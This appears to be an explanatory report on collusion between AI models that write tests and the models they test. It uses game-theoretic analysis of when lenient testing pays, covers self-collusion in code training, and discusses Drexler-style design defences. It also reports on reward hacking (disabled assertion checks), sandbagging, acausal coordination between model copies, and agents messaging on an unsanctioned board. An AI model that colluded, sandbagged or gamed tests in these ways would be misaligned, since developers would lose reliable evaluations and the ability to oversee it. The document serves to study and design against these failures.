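# Incentives for collusion when AI systems generate tests for other AI systems

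## What counts as collusion between a model that writes tests and a model that takes them?

AI developers now use AI models to write many of the tests, exercises and attacks that other AI models face. For example, one model writes checks for another model's program, or invents a scenario to see whether the other model will lie under pressure. This saves a great deal of human labour, but it also makes the quality of the test depend on the model that writes it. A developer who relies on a weak test is reassured about a model that may be faulty.

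*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that many promising approaches to AI safety rely on AI systems not cooperating with each other. Its examples include adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks by being exposed to them, and scalable oversight, in which models help people supervise work too hard for people to check alone. These methods work less well if each model benefits from being lenient with the other. Economists would call that collusion, a problem they know from cartels and factory inspectors. But much of what looks like collusion between models is something else and needs different remedies, so the term needs a precise definition.

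### Who writes, who answers, who decides

The *generator* is the model that writes the test, task, attack or audit scenario. The *target* is the model that responds to it. The *judge*, which may be a person, a program or a third model, decides how well the target did. The *principal* is the group of people who want an accurate test and set the rewards, usually the developer or an outside evaluator. Five common arrangements fill the first three roles differently.

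| Arrangement | Generator | Target | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Model that writes short checks for a program | Model that wrote the program | Computer that runs the program against the checks |
| Training tasks | Model that sets exercises | Model that learns from them | Program or model that marks the answers |
| Red-team attacks | Model that writes prompts meant to provoke harmful output | Model that responds to them | Person or model that rates the responses |
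| Audits | Auditor model that stages scenarios | Model under examination | Model that scores the transcripts |
| Debate | Each debater, when it argues | The other debater, which must answer | Person or model that picks the winner |

People hand test writing to models for different reasons. A unit test calls one function with a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer, and good ones take people a long time to write. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-A1* that even carefully curated benchmarks typically hold three to five tests per question, too few to tell a correct program from one that passes by luck. A fixed set of training tasks also becomes too easy as the learner improves. In red teaming, a model can write thousands of attacks, more than people can. For audits, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and an auditing tool called Petri, says that the volume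 and complexity of possible behaviours far exceed what researchers can test by hand. In debate, a second model looks for flaws in an answer that is too hard for the judge to check alone.

### Rewards and games

Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a background note on pricing software and similar tools, describes this as trial and error in which the algorithm varies its actions, observes the value of a reward function, and tries to maximize it. Developers don't specify how to earn the reward, so the algorithm can settle on a method they didn't intend. In *self-play*, the model's practice partner is a copy of itself or the same model in a second role. An earlier OECD paper, *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), gives the example of Libratus, a poker program that played trillions of hands against itself, starting with random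 play, before it beat top human players in January 2017.

The reward is a proxy for what the principal wants, and a model can sometimes earn it without doing what the principal wants. Anthropic describes this behaviour, called *reward hacking*, as achieving a task "in letter but not in spirit". Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's old evaluation logs for it. In at least 0.2% of the logs from a software-repair benchmark, models succeeded by disabling the assertion checks, the lines that make a unit test fail. In at least 4.8% of the logs from an internal hacking benchmark, models succeeded by crashing a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. In both cases the target acted alone, and whoever wrote the test gained nothing.

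Explaining when two models would collude requires two ideas from game theory. A *zero-sum game* is one in which each player's gain equals the other's loss, as in two-player poker. The players have no reason to collude, because no outcome is better for both. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road both earn more if both charge high prices. On any single day, either could undercut the other and take most of the customers, so high prices are not an equilibrium. If the stations compete every day, high prices can last, because a station that undercuts the other has to expect retaliation the next day.

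### The definition

Economists usually use "collusion" to mean that last outcome. *Algorithms and Collusion* defines it as firms coordinating to raise profits above those in the non-cooperative equilibrium, which may harm consumers.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models a situation closer to the testing problem. A worker makes pieces, an inspector samples them and counts the faulty ones, and the firm's owner sees only the inspector's report and the delivery. If the owner can observe every payment, a flat wage is a cheap remedy because it leaves the inspector no reason to lie. If the worker and inspector can pay each other in secret, they do best by under-reporting faults and splitting the proceeds, which makes the inspector useless to the owner.

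Between models, the training set-up can take the place of the hidden payment. For instance, a reward may rise for both models when the target passes, or a single model may collect both rewards. Wang and colleagues describe the single-model case. When one model writes both the program and its tests, and can see the program while writing the tests, its rewards for passing code offset its penalties for weak testing. They call the result "self-collusion".

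*Collusion* between a generator and a target is behaviour by the two that benefits both and makes the test less informative to the principal. Each model's benefit is measured against what it would have received if the generator had written the best test it could, and it must depend on what the other model does. An accidental benefit does not count. The benefit must explain the behaviour, either because training reinforced the behaviour that produced it or because a model's reasoning aimed at it.

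This definition deliberately leaves out secrecy and intent. Classic definitions include secrecy, and most classic cases break some law or rule, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that it is hard to say simple systems intend to collude, and uses "unwanted cooperation" instead. The definition here is narrower because it requires both sides to benefit.

That requirement excludes some cases that look bad. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had language models play five sellers and five buyers of metal over 30 rounds, in a market where the competitive price was $90. Sellers that could message each other asked for more than $90 on average, and their prices moved closer together. Yet their total profit averaged about $451, against $613 for sellers without messages. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the messages may not have reduced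 profit, but there is no sign that they increased it. By the definition above, this was a failed attempt at collusion.

A cartel is also harder to sustain than collusion would be in some testing arrangements. Each cartel member can profit by cheating on the others, so a cartel needs three things, according to *Algorithms and Collusion*: a common policy, a way to monitor it, and punishment for deviations. A generator and a target that both earn reward whenever the target passes may need none of these, since neither gains by cheating on the other.

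### With and without messages

Economists divide collusion into explicit and tacit. Explicit collusion rests on a written or spoken agreement. In tacit collusion, which this report calls *tacit coordination* when models do it, each side works out or learns its own best strategy, and the strategies happen to support each other even though the sides exchange no messages. Competition law generally prohibits the agreement but not the same outcome reached without one. The distinction matters little to a principal assessing the damage, because the test is equally uninformative either way.

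The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion matters for detection, because reading the messages between two models can only reveal what they put into words. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) examined one environment in which collusion arose without instruction, and only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes stated the coordination in the transcript. The distinction is not sharp, however. Agrawal and colleagues count it as tacit when a seller lowers its asking price by one cent to signal a wish to cooperate, though such a signal is close to a message.

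The best-studied examples of tacit collusion come from pricing software. The OECD note cites several simulations in which reinforcement-learning algorithms learned to set prices above the competitive level without communicating, though another study it mentions found that they reach such prices slowly and often fail to. The note also reports field data from Germany, where margins rose 28% in local markets with two petrol stations once both had adopted pricing algorithms, while prices did not change where a station had no rival. Such a rise could mean that the algorithms failed to learn to compete or that they learned not to. A weak test is ambiguous in the same way, because the generator may never have learned to test well, or it may have learned in training that testing well is not rewarded.

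### One missed bug, five explanations

Suppose a developer asks one model, the coder, for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The function works for lists of odd length, but for even lengths it returns the larger of the two middle numbers instead of their average, so the list 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 3 instead of 2.5. A second model, the tester, writes five tests, all with odd-length lists. The program passes all five and the developer ships it. Wang and colleagues run every generated test against a known correct solution, which exposes wrong answers in the tests. That check would not have helped here, because the five tests contain no wrong answers and their fault is that they omit even-length lists.

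The collusion would be *explicit* if the coder had left a comment in the program asking for odd-length lists only, the tester had complied, and both had earned reward from the pass. The tester could comply in more than one way. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports their findings from one who agrees to stop looking. A tester that runs an even-length list, sees the failure and deletes the test is like the first supervisor, while one that never tries an even-length list is like the second.

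Without the comment, the same result could come from *tacit coordination*. If the tester's reward rose with the pass rate throughout training, easy tests would have earned more reward than thorough ones. The tester would then have drifted towards easy tests, and the coder's training would never have penalised the fault.

A *shared blind spot* requires no incentive. Both models may descend from the same base model and treat the median as "the middle one", overlooking lists of even length. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Anthropic that agents sharing one underlying model tend to make similar choices, so a mistake by one is likely to appear in many others. The passing result may still earn both models a reward, but the reward does not explain the miss, because the tester would miss this bug even if the developer gave it a large reward for every bug it found.

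The *generator can also game its reward* at the target's expense. Here the tester earns reward for each valid test, whether or not it exposes a fault, so it uses odd-length lists, which are the easiest to get right. When the developer later runs a stricter check, the coder loses reward over a fault that a decent test would have caught earlier. Wang and colleagues warn that, in their own design, putting too much weight on validity encourages trivial tests. Too little weight risks invalid tests, and a tester rewarded for failures could then gain by marking a correct program wrong, which would also cost the coder reward.

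Last, the tester may be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below its ability. It could find the bug but holds back for a reason unrelated to the coder, perhaps to appear less capable than it is. It would gain the same benefit no matter who wrote the program or how the program fared. A coder can also sandbag by handing in worse work than it could produce.

All five stories leave the same record of five tests and five passes, so the developer needs other evidence to tell them apart, and each kind has a weakness. The rewards are the easiest to establish, since the principal set them, but a habit learned in training can outlast the reward that produced it. To learn whether the tester was able to find the bug, the developer can give the same model the same program in a separate session and reward it for finding faults. If it finds the bug, it had the ability. Failure is harder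 to interpret, because the model may be sandbagging again or may have lost the skill through long training on easy tests.

The remaining check is to give the tester a program from an unrelated model that contains the same bug. The tester must get no reward for passing this program, but the rest of its reward must stay the same. Otherwise, a tester that is rewarded for every pass will be lenient with every model, and its leniency will look like an inability to detect the bug.

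| Category | Who gains from the weak tests? | Could the tester find the bug? | Same bug in a stranger's program, whose pass earns the tester nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit collusion | Both, each through the other | Yes, and the two exchanged messages about it | Tester catches it |
| Tacit coordination | Both, each through the other | Usually yes, with no messages | Tester catches it, unless training has worn the skill away |
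| Shared blind spot | Perhaps both, but changing the rewards does not change the result | No | Tester misses it |
| Generator games its reward | Tester gains, coder loses | Either | Tester writes the same cheap tests and misses it |
| One-sided sandbagging | Tester, if anyone, for reasons unconnected with the coder | Yes | Tester holds back again |

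## When do the rewards make collusion worthwhile?

A developer who suspects a test generator of leniency can start by examining the rewards, because the developer set them. A small game shows which rewards would give the generator a motive to be lenient. One generator writes one test for one target that has a fault. The generator can choose a rigorous test, which exposes the fault, or a soft test, which misses it. A rigorous test earns the generator +1 and the target −1, and a soft test reverses these rewards. Both models know the rewards.

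The rewards add up to zero in both cases, so the game is zero-sum. The target would gain 2 from a soft test, and the generator would lose 2 by writing one. Even if the target could transfer reward to the generator in exchange for a soft test, no transfer would leave both better off, because the target would gain only if it gave less than 2 and the generator would gain only if it received more than 2.

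Few real arrangements balance this exactly. Suppose both models also receive an outside benefit, b, whenever the target passes. The developer may have created b on purpose, for example by rewarding both models when a piece of software is finished, or may not know it exists. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater that maximises Φ + λΨ, where Φ is its reward for winning, Ψ measures its success at a hidden objective, and λ is the weight on that objective. Like λΨ, an unintended b affects a model's choices but does not appear in the developer's reward function.

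| Test | Generator | Target | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous, so the target fails | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Soft, so the target passes | −1 + b | 1 + b | 2b |

### How large the outside benefit must be

A generator that considers only its own reward in a single round writes a soft test if −1 + b > 1, that is, if b > 2. Above that level, the pair needs no agreement, because the generator gets a higher reward for leniency.

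The figure of 2 is the gap between the generator's ordinary rewards for the two tests when the judge can tell the tests apart. If the judge gives 1 for a rigorous test and 0.9 for a slightly soft one, the gap is only 0.1, and any b above 0.1 is enough to make collusion worthwhile. Holland and colleagues find similar slack in a formal debate protocol, where small biases in a debater's claims do not change who wins. The debater can therefore use these biases to serve a hidden objective without losing reward.

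Suppose the target can pay the generator an amount t for a soft test. The generator accepts if −1 + b + t > 1, or t > 2 − b. The target pays if 1 + b − t > −1, or t < 2 + b. Some payment satisfies both conditions whenever b is above zero. With b = 0.1, any payment between 1.9 and 2.1 leaves both better off. The two benefits need not be equal, since the payment can redistribute them. If the generator's benefit is zero and the target's is 0.2, the pair still has 0.2 to share. Removing the generator's benefit from a pass therefore prevents collusion only if the target cannot pay.

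Language models seldom have money to hand over, but they can return favours. Suppose the two models swap roles after every round, with no fixed end, and each values the next round's reward at a fraction δ of this round's. Each writes soft tests as long as the other does, and after one betrayal both write rigorous tests forever. A generator that keeps to the deal receives −1 + b now, 1 + b in the next round as the target, and so on in alternation. The total is

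(−1 + b) + δ(1 + b) + δ²(−1 + b) + … = b/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 + δ).

A generator that betrays the deal earns 1 now, then −1 as the target of a rigorous test, then 1 again:

1 − δ + δ² − … = 1/(1 + δ).

Keeping the deal is at least as good when b/(1 − δ) ≥ 2/(1 + δ), which gives

b ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

If future rewards carry no weight (δ = 0), the threshold is 2, the same as for the lone generator. It falls to about 0.67 at δ = 0.5, to 0.105 at δ = 0.9 and to 0.01 at δ = 0.99. The threat to write only rigorous tests from then on is credible because, for any b below 2, a rigorous test is the generator's best choice once no future favour depends on which test it writes.

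The weight δ also covers the chance that the pair meets again. Two models that value future rewards as much as present ones but have a 50% chance of another round together behave as if δ were 0.5. When b is below 2, a known last round rules out the deal. The generator in that round has no future favour to lose, so it tests rigorously. The generator in the round before therefore has none to lose either, and the same holds for every earlier round. Tirole similarly argues that long-run relationships in human organisations help coalitions to enforce their deals, and he offers this as a reason why consulting firms and mobile corps of civil servants exist.

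The deal also depends on each side knowing whether the other has kept it. In this game the target learns this from its own result, so a developer might try to disrupt collusion by withholding results, but that may not be enough. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes how a cartel may enforce an agreement without observing any firm's prices, sales or costs.

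Reinforcement learning could lead to the same behaviour without either model doing this arithmetic. But the models would have to arrive at both the leniency and the retaliation by chance during training, and pricing algorithms in simulations often fail to do so.

### What a collusion-proof contract costs

In the economists' version of the problem, a contract is *collusion-proof* if no side deal would leave both the supervisor and the worker better off. This is stricter than the usual requirement that nobody gains by cheating alone.

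In the test-writing game, the developer can prevent collusion by paying the generator a large enough bonus, r, for each fault it exposes. The generator then gains from writing a soft test only if the target pays it more than 2 + r − b, while the target still gains only if it pays less than 2 + b. No deal is possible once r ≥ 2b. The bonus must therefore at least equal the pair's total gain from colluding without it, including the target's share.

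A penalty can replace the bonus if faults come to light later. Suppose a missed fault surfaces in use with probability q and the generator then loses L. The condition becomes r + qL ≥ 2b. With b = 0.1 and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a penalty of 2 is enough without any bonus. Tirole makes a similar point about his factory inspector, who is useless only if the owner has no other information about quality. If the owner also observes something related to quality, the inspector's pay can depend on it, which gives the inspector a reason to be strict with the worker. If the inspector does not mind risk, the owner can even take a fixed income and leave all further gains and losses to the inspector, who then has no reason to misreport quality.

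A firm pays such bonuses out of its profits. A developer can raise a training reward without spending money, but a large bonus for exposing faults also gives the tester a reason to invent them. Whether that matters depends on whether the evidence can be forged. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, shows that when a supervisor monitors a worker's effort, possible collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, which the supervisor can withhold but cannot forge. A failing unit test is close to hard information if someone has confirmed the expected answer, because anyone can run the test again. An auditor model's opinion that a transcript looks deceptive is not hard information, and neither are the faulty-piece counts in Tirole's example, which the inspector can forge.

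Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal doesn't need to guard against deals in which the supervisor agrees to stop looking, if looking is likely to produce information and takes few resources. Unit tests fit that description better than long audits do.

Tirole identifies the loss of discretion as a further drawback. To limit what a supervisor can sell, organisations replace judgement with impersonal rules and avoid incentive schemes that would otherwise work well. A developer who makes the tester follow a fixed checklist likewise gives up some of the flexibility that made a model attractive as a tester.

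Private information can prevent colluders from reaching a bargain that would benefit both sides. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) models agents who can communicate and collude while each keeps some information private. Economists had often assumed that agents could not enforce side agreements, or that the principal could prevent them without giving anything up. Suppose the generator has no outside benefit, so it wants at least 2 for a soft test. The target's outside benefit is either 0.1 or 1, with equal chances, and only the target knows which. If the generator asks for 2.05, it always gets a deal and gains 0.05. If it asks for 2.9, it gains 0.9 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is better on average. A generator that maximises its own gain therefore loses half of the possible deals. Copies of one model probably know more about each other than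 strangers do, so they would lose fewer deals this way.

### Rewards that depend on another model's report

Standard contract theory assumes that the principal knows roughly what the agents want and can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops both assumptions. The designer is unsure of the agents' preferences, and the agents can hide abilities but cannot fake them. Because rewards in training are free and have no upper limit, the designer can also use schemes that no employer could afford.

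One of these schemes is *peer scoring*, which rewards a report according to how well it predicts another agent's report. The worked example fits testing well if the two agents are models that review a program. Half of all programs are safe. When a program is safe, both reviewers see a good sign. When it is unsafe, one sees a good sign and the other a bad one, and each is equally likely to see the bad one. The developer wants both to approve safe programs and reject unsafe ones, but each reviewer would rather approve everything. Under the scheme, they approve only if both report a good sign, and an extra term in the reward cancels their preference for approving.

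A reviewer that sees a good sign should believe there is a two-in-three chance that its partner saw one too. A reviewer that sees a bad sign can be certain that its partner saw a good sign. The scoring rule turns these beliefs into the following rewards.

| Own report | Partner reports good | Partner reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Bad | 1 | −1 |

If its partner reports honestly, a reviewer gets a higher expected reward by doing the same. When it has seen a good sign, its expected reward is 5/9 for reporting it and 1/3 for lying. When it has seen a bad sign, its expected reward is 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for lying. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with large enough rewards, peer scoring can implement any feasible rule, as long as agents with different private information also have different beliefs about their partners.

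The condition for honesty considers only one agent deviating at a time, however, and under the same rewards two agents could gain by lying together. If both always report a good sign, each earns 7/9 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 for honest reporting. With this joint lie, the developer ships every program, and half of them are unsafe. Multiplying all the rewards by a larger constant doesn't help, because the gain from lying together grows in the same proportion.

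The joint lie needs enforcement because one reviewer can earn 1 by reporting bad while the other always reports good. If the reviewers work together repeatedly and return to honesty after a betrayal, the lie is worth keeping up when (7/9)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + (2/3)δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3.

In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) study collusion among agents whose private information is correlated, as it is here. They prove that the principal can do as well with a contract that resists collusion (in a weak sense they define) as with any other. But the best such contract falls short of the efficient outcome that the principal could reach if the agents did not collude. The result concerns public goods, so it gives no figure for AI testing, but it suggests that peer scoring becomes less effective when the agents can make deals.

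Bergemann and colleagues also propose *coupled rewards*. Two agents each choose a number that should match a true value, and each has a private bias. If the biases point in opposite directions and follow a known relationship, rewards based on the difference between the two numbers can reveal both biases and cancel them. According to the paper, penalising disagreement alone would not be enough, because both agents could settle on the same wrong number.

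Side payments change the outcome here too. Under the paper's reward formulas, agents with biases of +3 and −1 that could pay each other would do best if both answered about 1 too high. Agents with biases of +1 and −1 would gain almost nothing from colluding. As in the test-writing game, collusion is pointless when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed.

A third scheme in the paper has a weak monitor supervise a more capable model. If the monitor can set that model's rewards freely, it steers the model towards its own bias. The human can prevent this by offering the monitor a limited menu of reward schedules, designed so that an honest diagnosis is the monitor's best choice. The proof requires only an upper limit on the monitor's bias, but it assumes that the two models choose separately, with no deal between them.

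### How copies might coordinate without messages

Repetition and side payments are two ways to enforce a deal. Copies of one model may have a third, because each can learn something about its partner by examining itself. For example, suppose two copies write tests for each other at the same time, so that each earns one reward as a generator and one as a target.

| Own test | Partner's test is soft | Partner's test is rigorous |
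|---|---|---|
| Soft | 2b | b − 2 |
| Rigorous | 2 + b | 0 |

For b between 0 and 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its partner does, a model earns 2 − b more by writing a rigorous test than a soft one, but both models earn more when both write soft tests than when both write rigorous ones.

A *focal point* is a choice that stands out to both sides. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the example of people who had to meet in New York without arranging where or when, and who tended to choose Grand Central Station at noon. In testing, a focal point can help two models coordinate on which inputs to neglect. A coder that skips part of the work has to guess which inputs the tester will leave out, and both may settle on lists of even length because that is the obvious case to forget.

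Coordinating on a focal point requires the same choices to be obvious to both models. This is more likely for copies of one model than for different models, although different prompts could make copies diverge. A focal point also doesn't resolve the prisoner's dilemma, because knowing where its partner expects leniency gives a model no reason to provide it. The developer can also find the focal point by asking another copy which inputs it would leave out, and then test those inputs.

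Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) addresses the dilemma. In his model, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. One such program could follow the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, write a soft test; otherwise write a rigorous one". Two copies of this program write soft tests and earn 2b each. A player that submits anything else against it faces a rigorous test and earns at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so leniency is a Nash equilibrium for any b above zero, even if the players interact only once and never negotiate. Tennenholtz proves more generally that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone.

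These assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Each player must see the other's program and be sure that it is the one that will run. A language model cannot predict another model's behavior by reading its billions of weights, and its only information about its partner usually comes from its prompt, which may be false. The identity check also fails if a single character differs between the programs. Later versions replace this check with a proof about the other program or a simulation of it, but they still need reliable access to that program.

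A copy could do without that access if it took its own choice as evidence. It might reason that its partner has the same weights and faces the same decision, and so will probably choose as it does. Let p be the probability that the partner makes the same choice. A soft test then brings an expected 2bp + (b − 2)(1 − p), and a rigorous test brings (2 + b)(1 − p). The soft test is better if

p > 2/(2 + b).

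A probability above two-thirds is enough when b = 1, but the model would have to be more than 95% sure when b = 0.1. This is close to the earlier result for repeated play, where a benefit of 0.105 was enough at δ = 0.9.

Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, so a rigorous test remains better by 2 − b. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice indicates about the world, which makes the soft test reasonable when p is high. The model's choice depends on how it reasons after training, so a developer can't settle the matter by deciding which theory is right.

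The probability that copies will choose alike is also easy to overestimate. Copies with different prompts, roles or random sampling may choose differently despite having the same weights. In the original game the target has no choice, so a generator gains nothing from assuming that its copy will choose as it does. To have a reason to write soft tests, it would have to think of itself as choosing a policy for every copy, including those that will be targets. Averaged over both roles, a policy of soft tests earns b per round and a policy of rigorous tests earns zero. Training one set of weights on both rewards can produce soft tests without this reasoning, and this risk arises in code training.

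### Can many untrusted systems check each other?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that designers can arrange question-answering systems so that collusion fails, even if the systems are far more capable than people and each of them might try to deceive. This matters because using one model to check another offers little protection if highly capable models will always find some way to collude. Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the argument and lists six conditions that tend to disrupt collusion, each with a practical design choice that would produce it. The last column of the table below relates these conditions to the test-writing game.

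| Condition | Design choice | Effect in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Many actors | Several different systems propose answers | More models to include in the deal |
| One defector can ruin the deal | Several different critics check each answer | One rigorous test is enough |
| Different histories and opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have separate goals | Lower b, and lower p |
| Limited communication | Few, carefully chosen channels | Harder to agree or to pay |
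| Single decisions that others can barely observe | Fixed models with no memory between problems | δ close to zero |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Training limited to what each task needs | Models may not know that a deal is possible |

The broadest objection is that such a list underestimates the systems. If twenty systems much more capable than people could all do better by cooperating, a designer should not expect to have blocked every way of doing so. The objection is strong when the systems understand their situation and would gain a lot. But a shared gain does not guarantee collusion. In the test-writing game, the pair gains from colluding whenever b is above zero, yet without payments, repetition or correlated choices, they do not collude until b exceeds 2.

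Drexler also claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one arrangement that fails does not refute the claim. This makes the claim easier to defend but less useful to a developer, who has to know whether a particular arrangement works.

Drexler's first two conditions, many actors and sensitivity to defectors, reinforce each other. Suppose n generators each receive a reward of 1 or −1 for testing the same target, and the target passes only if all of them give it soft tests. Together the generators require more than n(2 − b) in compensation, and the target will give up less than 2 + b. A deal therefore requires b > 2(n − 1)/(n + 1). This threshold rises from zero for one generator to about 0.67 for two and 1.6 for nine.

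This calculation assumes that the generators are independent. Adding copies that always make the same choice achieves nothing, because nine of them are equivalent to one. In practice, large numbers do not prevent similar agents from coordinating either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Those agents were taking a test and had no dealings with its author, so the case is evidence about how easily agents coordinate, not about whether testers are lenient. A lone honest critic is also useful only if the judge believes it, which again requires evidence that the critic cannot forge.

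Developers cannot rely on diversity to reduce b to zero, because two systems have nothing to gain from each other only if their objectives are exactly opposed, and developers cannot control a neural network's objectives that precisely. But systems with unrelated goals have no special reason to side with each other against people, and the developer can compete for their cooperation with bonuses like r, at least while it still controls something they want. Diversity can also lower p, because a critic's own choices are a poor guide to what a proposer with a different history will do. Diversity is harder to achieve than the table suggests, since most large language models learn from much of the same text.

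Limiting communication makes it harder for models to bargain, but they can still coordinate without messages by using focal points or reasoning about what their copies would do. These limits work best when the channel is so narrow that a model can do little harm through it. For example, a model might suggest which branches a mathematical solver should explore first, while the solver checks every step. Bad suggestions would slow the solver down but could not make it accept a wrong answer.

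Drexler considers free communication between similar systems unnecessary and often undesirable, but developers now have commercial reasons to want it. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 LessWrong post, points out that they train models to coordinate on coding tasks too large for one agent. The post argues that this training will also teach unwanted coordination, because the two kinds of situation have much the same structure. It recommends studying the ability to collude separately from the inclination, and says that very simple measures would have stopped the OpenAI agents. These points leave room for Drexler's conclusion but weaken his premise that developers would choose the safe design for practical reasons anyway.

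Fixed models with no memory cannot retaliate against each other while they are in use. But they may have been trained over many rounds with the same partner, and their weights can preserve a habit of leniency learned there. A model paired with a copy of itself also doesn't need a second round to have a reason to collude if it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose.

The last condition, ignorance of the situation, is easy to arrange for a tester. It can receive a program and instructions without learning who wrote the program or who benefits if it passes. Critics reply that language models have read a great deal about game theory and AI testing. A model can't infer from that general knowledge that this particular author will return a favour, but it may identify the author if it recognises the program's style as its own.

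## What happens when one model writes both the code and its tests?

Reinforcement learning for code often uses unit tests to score programs. The model writes several programs for one problem, and each program's reward is the share of tests it passes. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Training then makes higher-scoring programs more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, so it reinforces faults that every test misses.

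The easiest way to get more tests is to have the model that writes the programs write the tests too. Wang and colleagues built their system, Code-A1, to avoid a dilemma in this arrangement. If the model sees only the problem when it writes tests (*black-box* testing), the tests are generic and miss faults peculiar to one program. If it also sees the program (*white-box* testing), it can target those faults, but it can also avoid testing for them, which makes self-collusion possible when one model is rewarded for both the code and the tests.

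One of their examples shows what a good white-box tester can do. The task was to list every distinct set of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. One program found the right sets but sometimes listed the same set twice. It passed the human-written tests and the tests that the tester wrote before training. After training, the tester wrote inputs such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which expose the repetition. (The problem statement forbids duplicates, so a careful black-box tester could have found this fault too.)

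### Two rewards and their sum

Code-A1 splits the work between two models that start from the same weights. When a problem comes up for the first time, the coder's reward is P, the pass rate of its program on the new tests. The tester's reward is

αV + (1 − α)(1 − P),

where V is the share of its tests that are valid and α is the weight on validity. A valid test runs on a known correct solution, repeats no other test and predicts the right answer. Suppose all the tests are valid and α is 0.5, the value that Wang and colleagues chose. The table shows what happens if the tester switches from tests that the program passes 40% of the time to tests that it always passes.

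| | P = 0.4 | P = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder's reward | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tester's reward | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.5 | +0.3 |

A separate tester loses reward by writing soft tests, but an agent that maximised the sum of the coder's and tester's rewards would gain from them, because the coder gains twice what the tester loses. As long as the tests are valid, the sum equals 1 + αP, so at α = 0 it is always 1 and soft tests don't increase it.

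This surplus plays the same role as the outside benefit b in the test-writing game, but here it comes from how the rewards are scaled. If the developer multiplied the coder's reward by 1 − α, the two rewards would sum to 1 at every pass rate. The coder would learn exactly as before, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels any constant factor. The extra 0.3 therefore matters only if some step in the training adds the two rewards.

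### What has to be shared

Using one set of weights for both roles does not add the rewards together. Let c be a program, t a test suite, and R_C and R_T the rewards for coding and testing. The term ∇ log π(t) is the change in the weights that makes t more likely. Training that maximises the sum follows the average of

(R_C + R_T)(∇ log π(c) + ∇ log π(t)).

Training that credits each role only with its own reward follows the average of

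R_C ∇ log π(c) + R_T ∇ log π(t).

Multiplying out the first expression gives a term that the second lacks, R_C ∇ log π(t), which makes a test suite more likely when the program passes it. This term favours soft tests. It comes from the shared reward and would remain even if the two roles had separate weights.

GRPO makes the difference stark. Suppose the tester writes four valid suites for one program, again with α = 0.5.

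| Pass rate | Tester's own reward | Compared with the average | Sum of both rewards | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.15 | 1.2 | −0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.05 | 1.3 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.05 | 1.4 | +0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 1.5 | +0.15 |

The tester learns to write the hardest suite when trained on its own reward, but training it on the sum pushes it just as strongly toward the softest. A smaller α would not weaken that push much, because dividing by the spread magnifies small differences in reward. If nothing else varied between the suites, α = 0.01 would have the same effect as α = 0.5.

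Several systems train one model in two roles but keep the rewards for each role separate. CURE, presented in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), updates the model once on the rewards for programs and once on the rewards for tests. SPIRAL trains a model on zero-sum games against itself. *Stratagem* (2026) explains that SPIRAL credits a player's moves using only that player's own result, which it compares with an average for that role.

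The separate averages serve a different purpose, which is to account for one role's advantage over another. In tic-tac-toe the first player usually does better, so *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) warns that a common average would misjudge both players. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports that performance fell without separate normalisation, mostly in competitive games and only mildly in the cooperative card game Hanabi. This evidence is about how well the models learn and has little bearing on collusion, because a common average shifts every test's score by the same amount and so does not favour soft tests.

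*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training every agent in a team on one collective score, with no separate credit for individuals. Similarly, a coding agent that writes a program and its tests in one session, and gets one reward at the end, receives no separate credit for the program and the tests.

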